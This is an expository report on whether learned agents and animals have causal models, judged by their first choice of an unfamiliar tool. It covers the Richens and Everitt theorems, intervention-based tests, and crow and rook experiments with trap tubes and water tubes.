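# Testing whether learned agents have causal models by their first choice of an unfamiliar tool

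## What a first choice among unfamiliar tools is meant to show

A tool-choice test gives an agent a task and several unfamiliar objects, only some of which can do the task, and records which object the agent takes first. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a program in a simulated world. Psychologists use these tests to ask whether apes, crows, children and patients with brain damage understand how tools work or have only learned which ones lead to a reward. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (2020), Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues proposed running the same kind of experiment on artificial agents.

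For example, a software agent might practise in simulated rooms with roughly realistic physics. Over many thousands of runs, it learns to use brown wooden sticks to rake in a reward, a green ball behind a grating. It then enters a new room where the ball is again out of reach, and it may pick up one of three unfamiliar objects: a brown rope, a short steel bar or a white plastic tube. Only the tube is both long enough to reach the ball and stiff enough to move it. The rope is longer and has the same colour as the practice sticks, but it buckles. The bar is stiff but too short.

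The agent's policy is the rule that turns its current input and any internal state into an action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights (the numerical strengths of its connections) by trial and error to increase expected reward. An episode is one continuous run, from reset to end. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a given agent. For example, the tube affords raking to an agent with a gripper but not to one that can only bump into things. The tube's functional properties are the features that make it work for this task, which are its length and stiffness.

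### What a causal model adds

An intervention sets one feature of a situation from outside and leaves the others alone, as when an experimenter makes a stick limp without changing its colour. A causal model represents what would change under an intervention, not only what tends to occur together. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) similarly defines a causal model as any model that distinguishes an agent's actions and interventions from its observations. In the usual notation, p(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x happens to hold, and p(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody makes x hold.

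Suppose, for example, that the practice rooms held equal numbers of stiff brown sticks and limp red straps, all the same length, and that stiff things fetched the ball nine times in ten and limp things once in ten, whatever their colour. In a table of correlations, p(fetch | brown) and p(fetch | stiff) would both be 0.9, giving no reason to favour stiffness over colour. But if a randomly chosen object were painted brown, its chance of fetching the ball would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as if it were painted red. So p(fetch | do(brown)) is 0.5, while p(fetch | do(stiff)) is still 0.9. Practising for longer in the same rooms would not reveal this difference. Lange and Kording make the general point that, when there is confounding, working out what causes what takes either prior knowledge of the domain or a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions.

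A model that only predicts the next observation can go wrong in the same way. After enough video of the practice rooms, it could predict nearly every frame by relying partly on colour, because colour always matched stiffness there. It is harder to say whether a model is causal when it also takes the agent's own actions as input. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a transition model, and it maps a state and an action to the next state and reward. It seems to meet Lange and Kording's definition of a causal model, at least in a thin sense, because it separates doing from seeing. But it may still be unable to predict what the same raking movement would achieve with a limper tool, which is what the new room tests. Shanahan and colleagues noted that, as of 2020, learned models of this kind typically predicted only the next few frames of visual input, pixel by pixel.

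### Ways to the right choice

Suppose the agent takes the tube. Several quite different histories could lie behind that.

- It was lucky. A blind pick succeeds one time in three, so an agent certain to take the tube is only three times as likely to produce this result as one that picks at random. A single correct choice is weak evidence even before any cleverer explanation comes in.
- The tube resembles a tool that brought reward before. It is straight and thin, as the practice sticks were, and the agent's reward history (the record of which objects or actions reward followed, for whatever reason) carries over to whatever looks most like them.
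- The agent has a general preference for some kinds of object, perhaps because they are large, pale or easy to grip, and the preference happens to point at the tube.
- It has met this problem, or a close likeness of it, in training. Such prior exposure lets it recall the answer without working anything out.
- It predicted, from a causal model, what each object would do to the ball.

In one family of animal experiments, birds drop objects into a tube of water to raise a floating piece of food, and only heavy or solid objects raise it much. Miller, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*, pointed out that every bird in these studies had first learned to drop stones or similar objects into a dry apparatus, and that the training objects were usually more like the functional test objects than the useless ones. A bird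 could therefore choose correctly on the first trial without understanding how objects displace water. *Western scrub-jays do not appear to attend to functionality*, which uses the same task, adds an innate bias and an association with the movement of the food as other possible explanations.

An agent can even take the right action while following a wrong plan. New Caledonian crows that have learned to open a box by pressing a platform with their beaks will sometimes drop a stone onto the platform when they can't reach it. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* offers three explanations: the crow tried to reach the platform with the stone and let go when the stone proved too short; the crow had learned that touching the platform with its beak brings food, and generalized this to touching it with a stone; or the crow understood that contact makes the platform collapse. Only the third involves a causal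 understanding of contact.

A rival rule is a non-causal rule that can yield the same choices as a causal model. An agent's choice in the room with the rope distinguishes a causal model from the rule "take the longest object", but not from the rule "take the thing most like a stick".

### When the agent did its learning

An agent can get better at a task at three different times. During training, its weights change. During an episode, its weights can stay fixed while it improves through memory or context. For example, it tries something else after the rope buckles. An agent with a transition model can also improve its choice by planning, predicting the likely outcome of using each object before it touches any of them. Planning adds no new evidence from the room, so any improvement comes from further computation on what the agent already had.

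An agent's first choice can't reflect learning from results in the new room, because there are no results yet. The agent may still learn by looking and touching before it chooses. If it nudges the rope and sees it sag, it has learned something about this rope, but nothing about whether ropes fetch balls. The experimenter decides whether to allow nudging. If it is allowed, the experiment tests whether the agent can use a property it already knows; otherwise the agent must also judge stiffness by eye.

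Shanahan and colleagues set a slightly looser standard. They ask for a transfer test, in which new problems share a causal principle with the training problems but differ in appearance or arrangement. They accept success on the first trial or after just a few, provided the agent needs no further training. Allowing a few failures is understandable with animals, which get distracted and nervous. It is more of a problem with an artificial agent that has a memory, because the agent may need only two or three failures to drop a bad rule and find a good one.

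### Degrees of unfamiliarity

The smallest change from training is a new appearance, such as the old stick painted blue. Even that could make the systems of a few years ago fail. Shanahan and colleagues describe networks trained on Atari video games that failed when the background colour or the size of objects changed in ways a human player would barely notice.

A stronger test uses a combination of familiar features that the experimenter has deliberately kept out of training. For example, the agent may have handled white things and stiff things, but never white stiff things. The combination can also be of physical pieces. *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018) reports that eight crows received pieces that were each too short to reach some food. Four joined pieces into working tools without being trained to do so, and one made tools of three and four pieces. According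 to the study, direct reinforcement cannot explain this behaviour, but the processes behind it are opaque.

A new functional property is a still larger change. For example, the reward might now float in water, so that density matters instead of length. A new environment changes the layout, the physics or the whole task. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) illustrates several kinds of transfer with a rake that has been used to fetch a coconut out of a pond. If the rake is missing, its owner might find a different object to do the same job. The owner might also use the rake to knock a coconut off a palm, or wave it at thieves. Waving it at thieves relies on properties of the rake that didn't matter for fetching.

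A successful agent deserves more credit when the test is more novel, as Shanahan and colleagues say, but novelty also makes failure harder to interpret. If stiffness never varied in training, the agent had no chance to learn that it matters, so a wrong choice is little evidence about its ability to form causal models. In a very unfamiliar room, the agent may fail only because it no longer recognizes the tube as an object. When Shanahan and colleagues wrote, nobody had a precise measure of how much a test differs from training, and they list this among the open questions.

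### Why tools, and why some authors are unconvinced

Much research on causal learning deliberately excludes background knowledge. Participants see which events occur together and judge what causes what, in a setting where knowledge of the physical world doesn't help. In another line of research, people watch moving shapes and report whether one seemed to push the other. McCormack, Hoerl and Butterfill explain in *Tool Use and Causal Cognition* (2011) that tool tasks differ because a tool's success depends on its physical properties and on mechanical principles, and because the subject has to do something with the tool rather than watch. They also observe that the relevant properties are nearly always visible. This is essential for a first choice, because an agent that has no other evidence and can't see any difference between a working tool and a useless one can only guess, however good its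 causal model.

Evidence from patients with brain damage gives the method some support. The neuropsychologist Goldenberg, whose work McCormack and colleagues summarise, separates knowledge of how a tool is usually handled from mechanical reasoning about what an object could do. Some patients keep some skill with familiar objects but have no insight into how novel tools could work, while others mainly have trouble handling familiar tools. Goldenberg values tests with unfamiliar tools because they show whether a patient selects the right one before trying it.

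The philosopher Christopher Peacocke doubts that tool use can be evidence of causal understanding. An agent might get by on rules of the form "to get G, do A", with conditions that can mention functional properties, as in "when the object is rigid, to get G, do A". Combining such rules in new ways could produce behaviour that looks creative. Peacocke thinks that grasping causality requires beliefs about why the action works. He would look for evidence of it in the agent's explanations, or in its surprise when the mechanism is not what it expected. By contrast, John Campbell, in the same volume, counts tool use as intelligent when awareness of properties such as weight and sharpness directly shapes it, with no reasoning or theory in between.

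Part of this disagreement is over what "causal" should mean. James Woodward, also a philosopher, distinguishes knowing that something makes a difference to an outcome from knowing the mechanics that connect the two, and he thinks an agent could have either without the other. An agent might know that stiffness makes the difference without knowing how a push travels along a tube. Woodward would call that knowledge causal, but Peacocke would not. If a causal model is a representation of what would change if something were altered, it requires only knowledge of what makes a difference. The room with three objects tests for that more directly than for the knowledge of mechanics that Peacocke requires.

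### Does using a tool count as an intervention?

An agent that moves a ball with a tool is intervening in one sense, but it is disputed whether the agent represents its act as a change imposed from outside, with consequences that differ from those of seeing the same thing happen. Torresan and Baltieri say it is unclear whether tool use should qualify as intervention, and they describe an experiment on rats that involved no tools. The rats learned that a light came before both a noise and food. Later they were given a lever that produced the noise. They searched for food less after pressing the lever than when the noise came on by itself, as if they took their own press to explain the noise and so no longer treated it as a sign of the light. This suggests that rats distinguish between seeing and doing, but it does not show that they can set out to produce an effect by intervening on its cause.

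Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014), in *Of babies and birds*, use a demanding definition in which the agent must first infer a cause–effect relation from observation alone, then create a new behaviour to bring the effect about. They tested five New Caledonian crows, a species that makes tools in the wild, and 22 two-year-old children. While reaching for a treat attached to a block, each subject accidentally knocked the block onto a platform inside a clear box, and the platform tipped and released a second reward. The experimenters then put the block outside the box, and the subject had to pick it up and drop it through the correct one of six holes. No crow did this in 100 trials. Sixteen children did, although one solved it before seeing any demonstration. Three other crows learned the whole sequence when the experimenters rewarded each step, so the birds were physically able to do the task.

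The study tested only five birds, and Taylor and colleagues call for larger samples. A reply, *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, calls their conclusions premature on both methodological and theoretical grounds. If the result holds, skilled tool use can exist without the ability to turn an observed relation into a new action. The result would not show that the crows lacked other kinds of causal knowledge. Taylor and colleagues credited them with some in the 2014 study, including reasoning about hidden causal agents. Taylor (2020) later reviewed what he called a growing body of evidence that these crows do not reason about unobservable causal mechanisms.

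The two-stage definition seems too strict for the present question, which is about what the agent has come to represent, whatever the source. Under that definition, the agent with the tube performs no causal intervention, because it learned about sticks from its own rewarded actions and reuses a raking movement it already has. But Peacocke's worry remains, because the rule "when an object is long and stiff, rake with it" would also lead the agent to choose the tube. If the ball is instead round a bend in a pipe, where a stiff tube jams and a springy cable gets through, an agent following the rule would choose the tube again and fail. An agent that takes the cable at its first attempt, having never met a bend, must have used something more than that rule.

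A determined sceptic can always write a longer rule to explain a result afterwards. *More rope tricks reveal why more task variants will never lead to strong inferences* (Povinelli and Henley, 2020) takes this pessimism furthest, for higher-order causal reasoning in chimpanzees. Theorems about artificial agents are one way to make the argument precise, since they concern what an agent must represent if it chooses well across a wide enough range of altered settings.

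## What choices can prove about an agent's causal model

If an agent chose well however an experimenter altered the room, any rule a sceptic proposed to explain its choices would have to give the right answer for every alteration. Such a rule would contain as much information as a causal model of the room. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a theorem that formalises this intuition in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

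### A decision drawn as a causal graph

The theorem is about an agent that makes a single decision. Richens and Everitt draw the problem as a causal influence diagram, where chance nodes represent features of the environment, a decision node represents the agent's choice, and a utility node represents the reward. An arrow from a lamp to a pipe, for example, means that switching the lamp can directly change the pipe. Each chance node has a table that gives its probabilities for each state of its direct causes. Arrows into the decision node show what the agent can see when it chooses.

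A distribution shift is a change in the statistics of the environment between training and test. Richens and Everitt model shifts as interventions on the chance nodes. They consider only local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value, such as fixing a lamp to "on", switching it to its opposite state, or moving an object ten centimetres to the left. They also allow mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random. They leave out interventions that make one variable depend on another because these could create a loop. For example, making the lamp depend on the pipe would create a loop if the pipe already depended on the lamp, and an experimenter who doesn't yet know the graph can't rule that out.

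Regret is the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best policy for the altered environment. A regret bound δ means that the agent loses at most δ under any shift. The agent learns which shift has occurred but gets no practice in the new conditions, so its decision there is a first choice as this report uses the term.

The theorem also requires that the decision not affect any chance node that in turn affects the reward, and that the best decision depend on the state of the environment. If one tool were always best, an agent could always choose it without knowing anything about its surroundings.

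### Two tools and a hidden bend

Richens and Everitt illustrate their proof with a decision between two options and two hidden variables, and the same steps work for tools. Suppose a ball is stuck in a plastic pipe behind a wall, and the agent can push it out with a stiff tube or a springy cable. The tube earns a reward of 1 if the pipe is straight and 0 if it is bent. The cable is slow and earns 0.6 either way. A heat lamp is also behind the wall. The agent cannot see the lamp or the pipe when it chooses, but in its training records the lamp was on half the time, and the pipe was bent in 80% of cases with the lamp on and 20% with it off.

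Two mechanisms could have produced the same correlation between the lamp and the pipe in these records. Heat from the lamp may make the pipe sag. Or the pipe may be bent half the time for some unrelated reason, and a bend usually trips a switch that turns on the lamp.

Now the experimenter turns on the lamp by hand and tells the agent. Let b be the probability that the pipe is bent after this intervention. If heat bends the pipe, b is 0.8 and the tube earns 0.2 on average. If bends turn on the lamp, b is still 0.5 and the tube earns 0.5. The cable earns 0.6 and is the better choice in both cases. So when an optimal agent takes the cable, the experimenter learns only that b is at least 0.4.

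To find b itself, the experimenter uses a mixture. With probability q, the experimenter turns on the lamp and leaves the pipe alone. Otherwise, the experimenter turns on the lamp and also fixes the pipe straight. The agent knows q but not which of these happened. The tube's expected reward is then

q(1 − b) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − qb,

while the cable still earns 0.6. When q is small, the pipe is almost certainly straight and the tube is better. As q rises, an optimal agent switches to the cable at the point where 1 − qb = 0.6, which is q = 0.4/b. An experimenter who sees the switch at q = 0.5 can work out that b is 0.8. A switch at q = 0.8 would mean that b is 0.5. The same method, with the lamp turned off by hand, gives the probability of a bend in that case.

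| | Heat bends the pipe | Bends turn on the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bend when the lamp happens to be on | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a bend when someone turns the lamp on | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Best tool when someone turns the lamp on | cable | cable |
| Value of q at which the best tool changes | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a bend when someone turns the lamp off | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Best tool when someone turns the lamp off | tube | cable |

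If bends turn on the lamp, the chance of a bend is 0.5 whether the experimenter sets the lamp on or off, so the lamp has no effect on the pipe. The last row also shows that a single choice, made after someone turns off the lamp, can distinguish these two mechanisms. But this works only if the experimenter already knows that no other mechanism is possible. The experimenter can get the probabilities from the switching points without knowing this.

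A real agent makes mistakes. If its mistakes lose it at most 0.04 in expected reward, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55 when heat bends the pipe, and anywhere between 0.72 and 0.88 when bends turn on the lamp. These ranges don't overlap, so the experimenter can still tell the two cases apart. If the agent can lose up to 0.1, the ranges widen to 0.375 to 0.625 and 0.6 to 1, and a switch at 0.61 would fit both.

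### The general result

For a larger graph, Richens and Everitt fix all the variables except the ones they are working on, find a switching point, and solve for one unknown probability. They start with the direct causes of the reward and work backwards. They prove that, for almost all decision problems meeting their conditions, the optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the entire causal graph upstream of the reward and its probabilities. The exceptions have finely tuned numbers. For example, a variable might change how widely the outcomes spread without changing their average, and so never affect which decision is best.

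The choices of a nearly optimal agent yield only an approximate causal model. When the permitted regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. The recovered graph may lack weak causal links, but the method adds no false ones. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out low-regret decisions for these shifts. Richens and Everitt tested how well the method recovered the graph and the probabilities at different levels of regret, using 1,000 randomly generated problems with two hidden variables.

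The proof therefore uses a whole pattern of decisions, including the exact points at which they change, but typical tool experiments collect only a handful of choices.

### Recovering a model from an agent's goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. They assume a finite set of states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and these transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities.

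A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the rack, then taking the tube, then touching the ball. A goal can also include several alternative sequences, and completing any one of them is enough. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

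The recovery method resembles offering the agent a bet. Suppose that one pull with the tube, from a certain position, moves the ball with an unknown probability p. The agent can achieve its goal by pressing a left-hand button and then succeeding on at most k of 100 pulls, or by pressing a right-hand button and then succeeding on more than k. It has to make all 100 pulls and can't influence their results, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome. The experimenter starts with a low k, for which the right-hand button is better, and raises it until the agent switches to the left. If p is 0.9, an optimal agent switches at k = 90, the median number of successes. Dividing the k at which the agent switches by 100 gives the estimate of p.

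Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A bet on 100 pulls has a depth of 201, because each pull counts as two subgoals and the button as one. With p = 0.9 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.03. With only ten pulls, it could be as large as 0.095. An agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate has a bound of 0.06 at depth 201, and would need to maintain that rate to depth 801 for a bound of 0.03. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n. So even a fairly unreliable agent must have learned the transition probabilities accurately if it is equally reliable at very long goals. It may still not know the probabilities of rare transitions, because the error may be large compared with the probability itself.

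They tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals at a depth setting of 50, the mean error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But these agents planned with explicit models built from their experience, so the experiment shows that the method can extract a model when there is one, not how often other kinds of training produce one.

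### What a single short choice leaves open

In the bet on 100 pulls, the experimenter observes only the agent's first action. That action is informative because the agent is pursuing a long goal and the experimenter repeats the bet with different values of k. A typical tool test has neither feature, since the agent makes one choice and either gets the ball or doesn't.

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their very next action must achieve. The theorem states that even if such an agent is optimal for all of these goals, its policy implies no bounds on any transition probability. To behave optimally, the agent needs to know only which action is best for each state and goal. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is optimal there, so the agent's policy is consistent with any shared probability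 of a given outcome, from 0 to 1.

When an agent chooses the tube in a tool test, we therefore learn very little about how well it expects the tube to work. It would make the same choice if tubes worked 90% of the time and ropes 10%, or if tubes worked 12% of the time and ropes 10%. But if we know that the agent is optimal, we can infer that the tube is at least as likely to work as the rope. This ranking is useful when we want to know which features make a difference.

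Short tasks can still reveal a causal model, despite the theorem. The agent with the lamp and the pipe also makes a single decision with an immediate reward, and the experimenter could measure b exactly from its decisions. This was possible because the conditions varied in small steps and the experimenter could compare against the cable's known reward of 0.6. An experimenter can't make such a comparison with a myopic agent in a fixed environment.

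Most tool experiments have the simpler aim of finding out whether an agent follows the functional property or something that went along with it in training. Choices between the stiff brown sticks and limp red straps in the practice rooms couldn't distinguish "take the stiff one" from "take the brown one", but choices between other pairs of objects can.

| Objects on offer | "Take the stiff one" | "Take the brown one" |
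|---|---|---|
| Stiff brown or limp red | stiff brown | stiff brown |
| Stiff red or limp brown | stiff red | limp brown |
| Stiff red or limp red | stiff red | no preference |
| Stiff brown or stiff red | no preference | stiff brown |

The rules predict opposite choices only for the second pair. The last two pairs separate them less sharply, since an agent with no preference will often pick the same object by chance. How many such choices a test needs is a statistical question, but a test that offers only the first pair cannot separate the rules at any sample size. Even a perfect record on the second pair does not exclude other rules. If the stiff objects were also always heavier, an agent that always took the heavier object would have the same record.

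Richens and Everitt point out that some transfer problems contain a hidden causal discovery problem, which even a large set of training examples may not settle. If colour and stiffness always went together during practice, an agent that takes the stiff red object can't have learned to do so from the rewards. It was either lucky or got the preference from somewhere else, perhaps from handling the sticks and seeing which ones bent.

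### Assumptions open to question

The 2024 theorem requires good decisions under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable. No animal or program has passed a test like that. Richens and Everitt accept that this is a large set, and expect that an agent able to cope with fewer of these mixtures would yield a less complete model. That seems reasonable, but the theorem doesn't show which parts of the model a given small set of tests would reveal.

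A second worry is that the agent is told directly what the experimenter has changed. Real agents have to find out through their senses, and may see only that the room looks odd. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to known changes is the easier task, because an agent that can cope without being told could simply ignore the information. The harder task therefore requires at least the same knowledge. This defends the claim that a causal model is necessary, but it doesn't help an experimenter tell whether an agent that chose badly misunderstood the cause or failed to notice the change.

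The condition on the decision matters most for tools. An agent that rakes in a ball changes the ball's position, and that position brings the reward, which the condition forbids. The pipe example avoids this problem by treating the reward for each tool in each kind of pipe as known. The experimenter can then recover what the agent's choices imply about lamps and bends, but the fact that cables go round bends is already built into those rewards, and tool tests are usually meant to probe that fact. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to decisions that change the environment, because they use the condition mainly to simplify the proofs, but they did not prove this in the 2024 paper.

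The 2025 theorem covers actions that change the world, but it assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, which would not be true if stiffness were hidden. It also recovers less about causes. If the lamp and the pipe change within the same time step, the transition probabilities show how they change together after each action, but these probabilities almost always fit either one causing the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than achieving new goals in an old one. They add that transition probabilities contain some causal information, but leave open how much of it a capable agent must have.

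### A recoverable model may not be a represented one

Both theorems prove that somebody could reconstruct a model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent contains something that works as a model. Suppose a programmer knows that heat bends the pipe, works out the best tool for every combination of interventions to a fine precision, and stores the answers in a table. A program that looks up the answers will have almost no regret, and an experimenter could recover b = 0.8 from it, even though the programmer did all the causal reasoning.

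Richens and Everitt describe a policy with low regret as "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, and the table fits that description. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. A table is a less plausible explanation when a small network handles a vast number of situations it never met in training, but this argument relies on the network's limited storage, and neither theorem includes it.

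Researchers can also look inside the network. They typically train a simpler program, called a probe, to read features of the environment from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They then alter those activations and check whether the output changes as it should. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment with a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers edited its internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match the edited position, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is much better evidence that the network uses a representation of the board than correct moves alone would be. But Richens and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether the model of the environment is in the network, in the probe, or in the two together.

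Behaviour can also understate what an agent has represented, because an agent might predict accurately what each tool would do but plan so badly that it chooses the wrong one. Richens and colleagues offer a variation on their theorem for cases where the agent's model is itself wrong. It assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally by its own model, rather than that it does well in the real environment. The same procedure then recovers that model, mistakes included. A consistent pattern of wrong choices, such as always taking the brown tool, can therefore be as informative as a pattern of right ones. The opposite mismatch, correct answers alongside a wrong causal graph, occurs in tests with software tools.

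### Acting on what one has only watched

Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, argues that a choice is especially informative when an agent acts on a relation it has only observed. Suppose a broom leaning against a wall falls and hits a switch, and a light comes on. The agent then presses the switch to get light, though it has never been rewarded for pressing it or seen anyone else press it. Lansdell argues that the agent must have used a causal model to predict that its own press would also turn on the light. He quotes the primatologists Tomasello and Call, who wrote in 1997 that most of their colleagues would be astounded to see an ape shake a branch for fruit merely because it had watched the wind do so.

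The argument rules out both reward history and imitation, which few tool tests do. The example involves an accident because the falling broom intervenes on the switch from outside, which gives better evidence than noticing that switches and lights change together. Lansdell illustrates the difference with three flashing signals. In one version, each signal sets off the next. In another, the first signal sets off both of the others, one after a longer delay. With suitable probabilities, an observer who sees only the flashes can't tell the two versions apart, but an agent that can trigger the signals itself can.

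Lansdell also built a test for artificial agents. The agent first watches for 20 steps as a white box bounces between three buttons in a five-by-five grid. Only one of the buttons opens a door. The agent then has ten steps to move a grey box to the correct button and on to the door, which is too few to try every button. After about 200,000 trials, the agent had a high success rate. Lansdell takes this transfer from watching to acting as a key indicator of causal learning centred on interventions.

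The result is weaker evidence than the broom example because the agent had practised this task many thousands of times, with a reward for each success. The white box also turned red when it reached the working button. Training could therefore have produced the rule "go to the place where the box turned red", and a new trial would change only the place. The agent does learn from watching in each trial, but rewards over many earlier trials had shaped how it acts on what it sees.

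The falling broom also draws attention to the switch, so an agent that tends to touch whatever has just moved would press it even without such practice. An experimenter could control for this by letting brooms fall on two switches, only one of which turns on the light, and recording which switch the agent presses first.

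## Experiments with animals: trap tubes and water tubes

Much of the evidence on whether birds understand tools comes from two puzzles. In the trap tube, an animal has to get food out of a horizontal tube without losing it down a hole. In the water tube, it has to bring floating food within reach by dropping objects into the water. Birds often end up choosing well in both, but researchers disagree about what the birds knew when they started.

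### Holes and traps

The trap tube is a clear plastic tube with a visible hole in the middle. The animal pushes or pulls the food with a stick, and if the food reaches the hole, it drops into a trap and the animal can't get it back. An animal with a causal model of the tube would expect food to fall when nothing supports it. But an animal that has lost enough food could instead learn the rule "move the food away from the hole" and make the same choices.

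Most animals need a lot of practice to pass. Seed, Tebbich and colleagues tested eight rooks in 2006, and seven passed within 150 trials. Taylor, Hunt and colleagues tested six New Caledonian crows in 2009, and three passed within 150. Two out of five chimpanzees passed within 140. These totals appear in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, a 2014 review of the method by Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues. A bird that passes after so many trials has had dozens of chances to see food fall, so its success is weak evidence of what it knew at the beginning.

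The first trials of a transfer test are more informative. Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011) report in *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* that crows can transfer what they learn from the trap tube to a trap table, which looks different but has the same structure. So the crows had learned something more general than how to handle one apparatus. But they did not realise that food would pass straight through a hole with no base. They seem to have known to keep food away from holes without knowing what makes a hole a trap. Great apes did worse on transfer in a 2008 experiment by Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares. They solved both a tube and a table version but showed no sign of using what they learned from one to solve the other.

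Failure in a trap tube is also hard to interpret. Apes that mostly failed the standard version did much better when they could pull the food instead of pushing it, and all of them passed when they didn't need a tool, so the difficulty may lie in handling the stick. In a common control, experimenters turn the tube over so that the trap sits harmlessly on top. Animals that keep avoiding the trap may be following a rule about holes. But adult humans avoid it too, and even someone who understands the tube has no reason to stop, because avoiding a harmless trap has no disadvantage.

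### Stones in water

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water is high enough to drink. In 2009, Bird and Emery turned this into an experiment with four rooks. The rooks found a worm floating out of reach in a clear tube of water, with a pile of stones nearby, and dropped in stones until they could reach it. They had dropped stones before, but only into a dry tube to collapse a platform.

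Taylor and colleagues gave four New Caledonian crows five trials with the water tube, and none dropped a stone. The experimenters then put stones on a ledge beside the top of the tube, where a crow reaching for the food would knock them in by accident. The crows began dropping stones on purpose after seeing an average of about 12 such accidents. Later experiments tested whether birds that had learned to drop things into water knew which things to drop and where.

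Jelbert and colleagues gave six wild-caught crows a series of these choices, with 20 trials of each. They first trained the crows on the dry platform, and in most tasks they set the food 12 mm below each bird's reach. One task offered a tube of water and a tube of sand. Another offered rubber blocks, which sink, and polystyrene blocks, which float. A third offered solid objects and open wire frames of the same size and weight. A solid object raised the water by 7 mm and a frame by only 2 mm. Later that year, in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* (2014), Logan, Jelbert and colleagues repeated the series with eight more crows and some changes. Not every bird finished every task in either study.

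| Better option | Share of drops, Jelbert and colleagues | Share of drops, Logan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Water, not sand | 76% | 74% |
| Sinking object, not floating | 88% | 85% |
| Solid object, not hollow | 89% | 95% |
| Narrow tube, not wide, at the same water level | 39% | 64% |
| Wide tube, when the water in the narrow one is too low | 87% | 79% |
| Tube with a hidden connection to the food | 49% | 47% |
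| Tube with a visible connection to the food | not tested | 44% |

The first study's figure for the narrow tube is low partly because it counts every drop, and getting the food took about seven blocks in the wide tube but only two in the narrow one. The crows had 12 blocks, enough to get the food from either tube. On the first drop of each trial they chose the narrow tube 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Logan and colleagues supplied only four objects, enough to succeed in the narrow tube but not in the wide one. Four of six crows came to prefer the narrow tube, and three of those four switched to the wide tube when the narrow one held too little water. A simple liking for narrow tubes can't explain the switch, but the crows may have learned it during the test by watching how far the food rose.

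Results in other birds are similarly mixed. In *Performance of Azure-winged magpies in Aesop's fable paradigm*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) found that the magpies preferred water, heavy objects and solid objects but ignored the tubes' diameter and water level. *How Do Children Solve Aesop's Fable?* reports that two of four Eurasian jays learned to choose water over sawdust within 15 trials, while the other two showed no interest.

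Each percentage in the table covers 20 trials, most of which contain several drops, so a bird could start by choosing at random and still score 75%. Logan and colleagues therefore also reported each bird's first choice in its first trial. In the sand, floating and hollow tasks combined, 15 of 17 first choices were correct. Random guessing would do at least this well about once in 850 attempts. In the tasks about tube width and water level, only 5 of 10 were correct, and the result was the same for the two tasks with connected tubes.

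The 15 correct first choices out of 17 are weaker evidence than they seem. Six of them come from the solid and hollow task, in which no crow made a mistake before its eighth trial and the crows favoured solid objects anyway. Without that task, 9 of 11 first choices were correct, and guessing would do at least that well about 3% of the time. The same few birds made the choices in all three tasks, so the 11 choices are not independent.

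### Objects put back unused

Some crows rejected an object before they had seen what it would do. Taylor and colleagues offered four crows large and small stones. In the first trial, two of them picked up a small stone and put it down again before they had seen its effect on the water. When offered rubber and polystyrene blocks of the same size and colour, three of the four discarded a polystyrene block before they had dropped one into the water. In the first trial of that task, the crows dropped in every rubber block they picked up but only 46% of the polystyrene ones.

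A discard of this kind is a first choice, made after the bird has felt the object's weight, but it may not come from a causal model. A crow might put the polystyrene down because it expects light things to float, or because it prefers to use objects that feel like the stones it practised with.

A later task in the same study rules out one version of this second explanation. The crows had to get food out of a narrow crevice with a metal rod, a plastic rod or a piece of string, all the same length and width. Three of four crows discarded the string without trying it. They used the light plastic rod as often as the heavy metal one, so they had not developed a general preference for heavy objects. The task does not rule out a preference for heavy objects that applies only when there is a tube to drop them into.

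The crows also showed a limited understanding of water. When one tube held water and the other was empty, with the food taped inside it, they dropped only 20% of their stones into the water in the first trial. The figure rose to 60% over the first five trials.

### Cues that cause nothing

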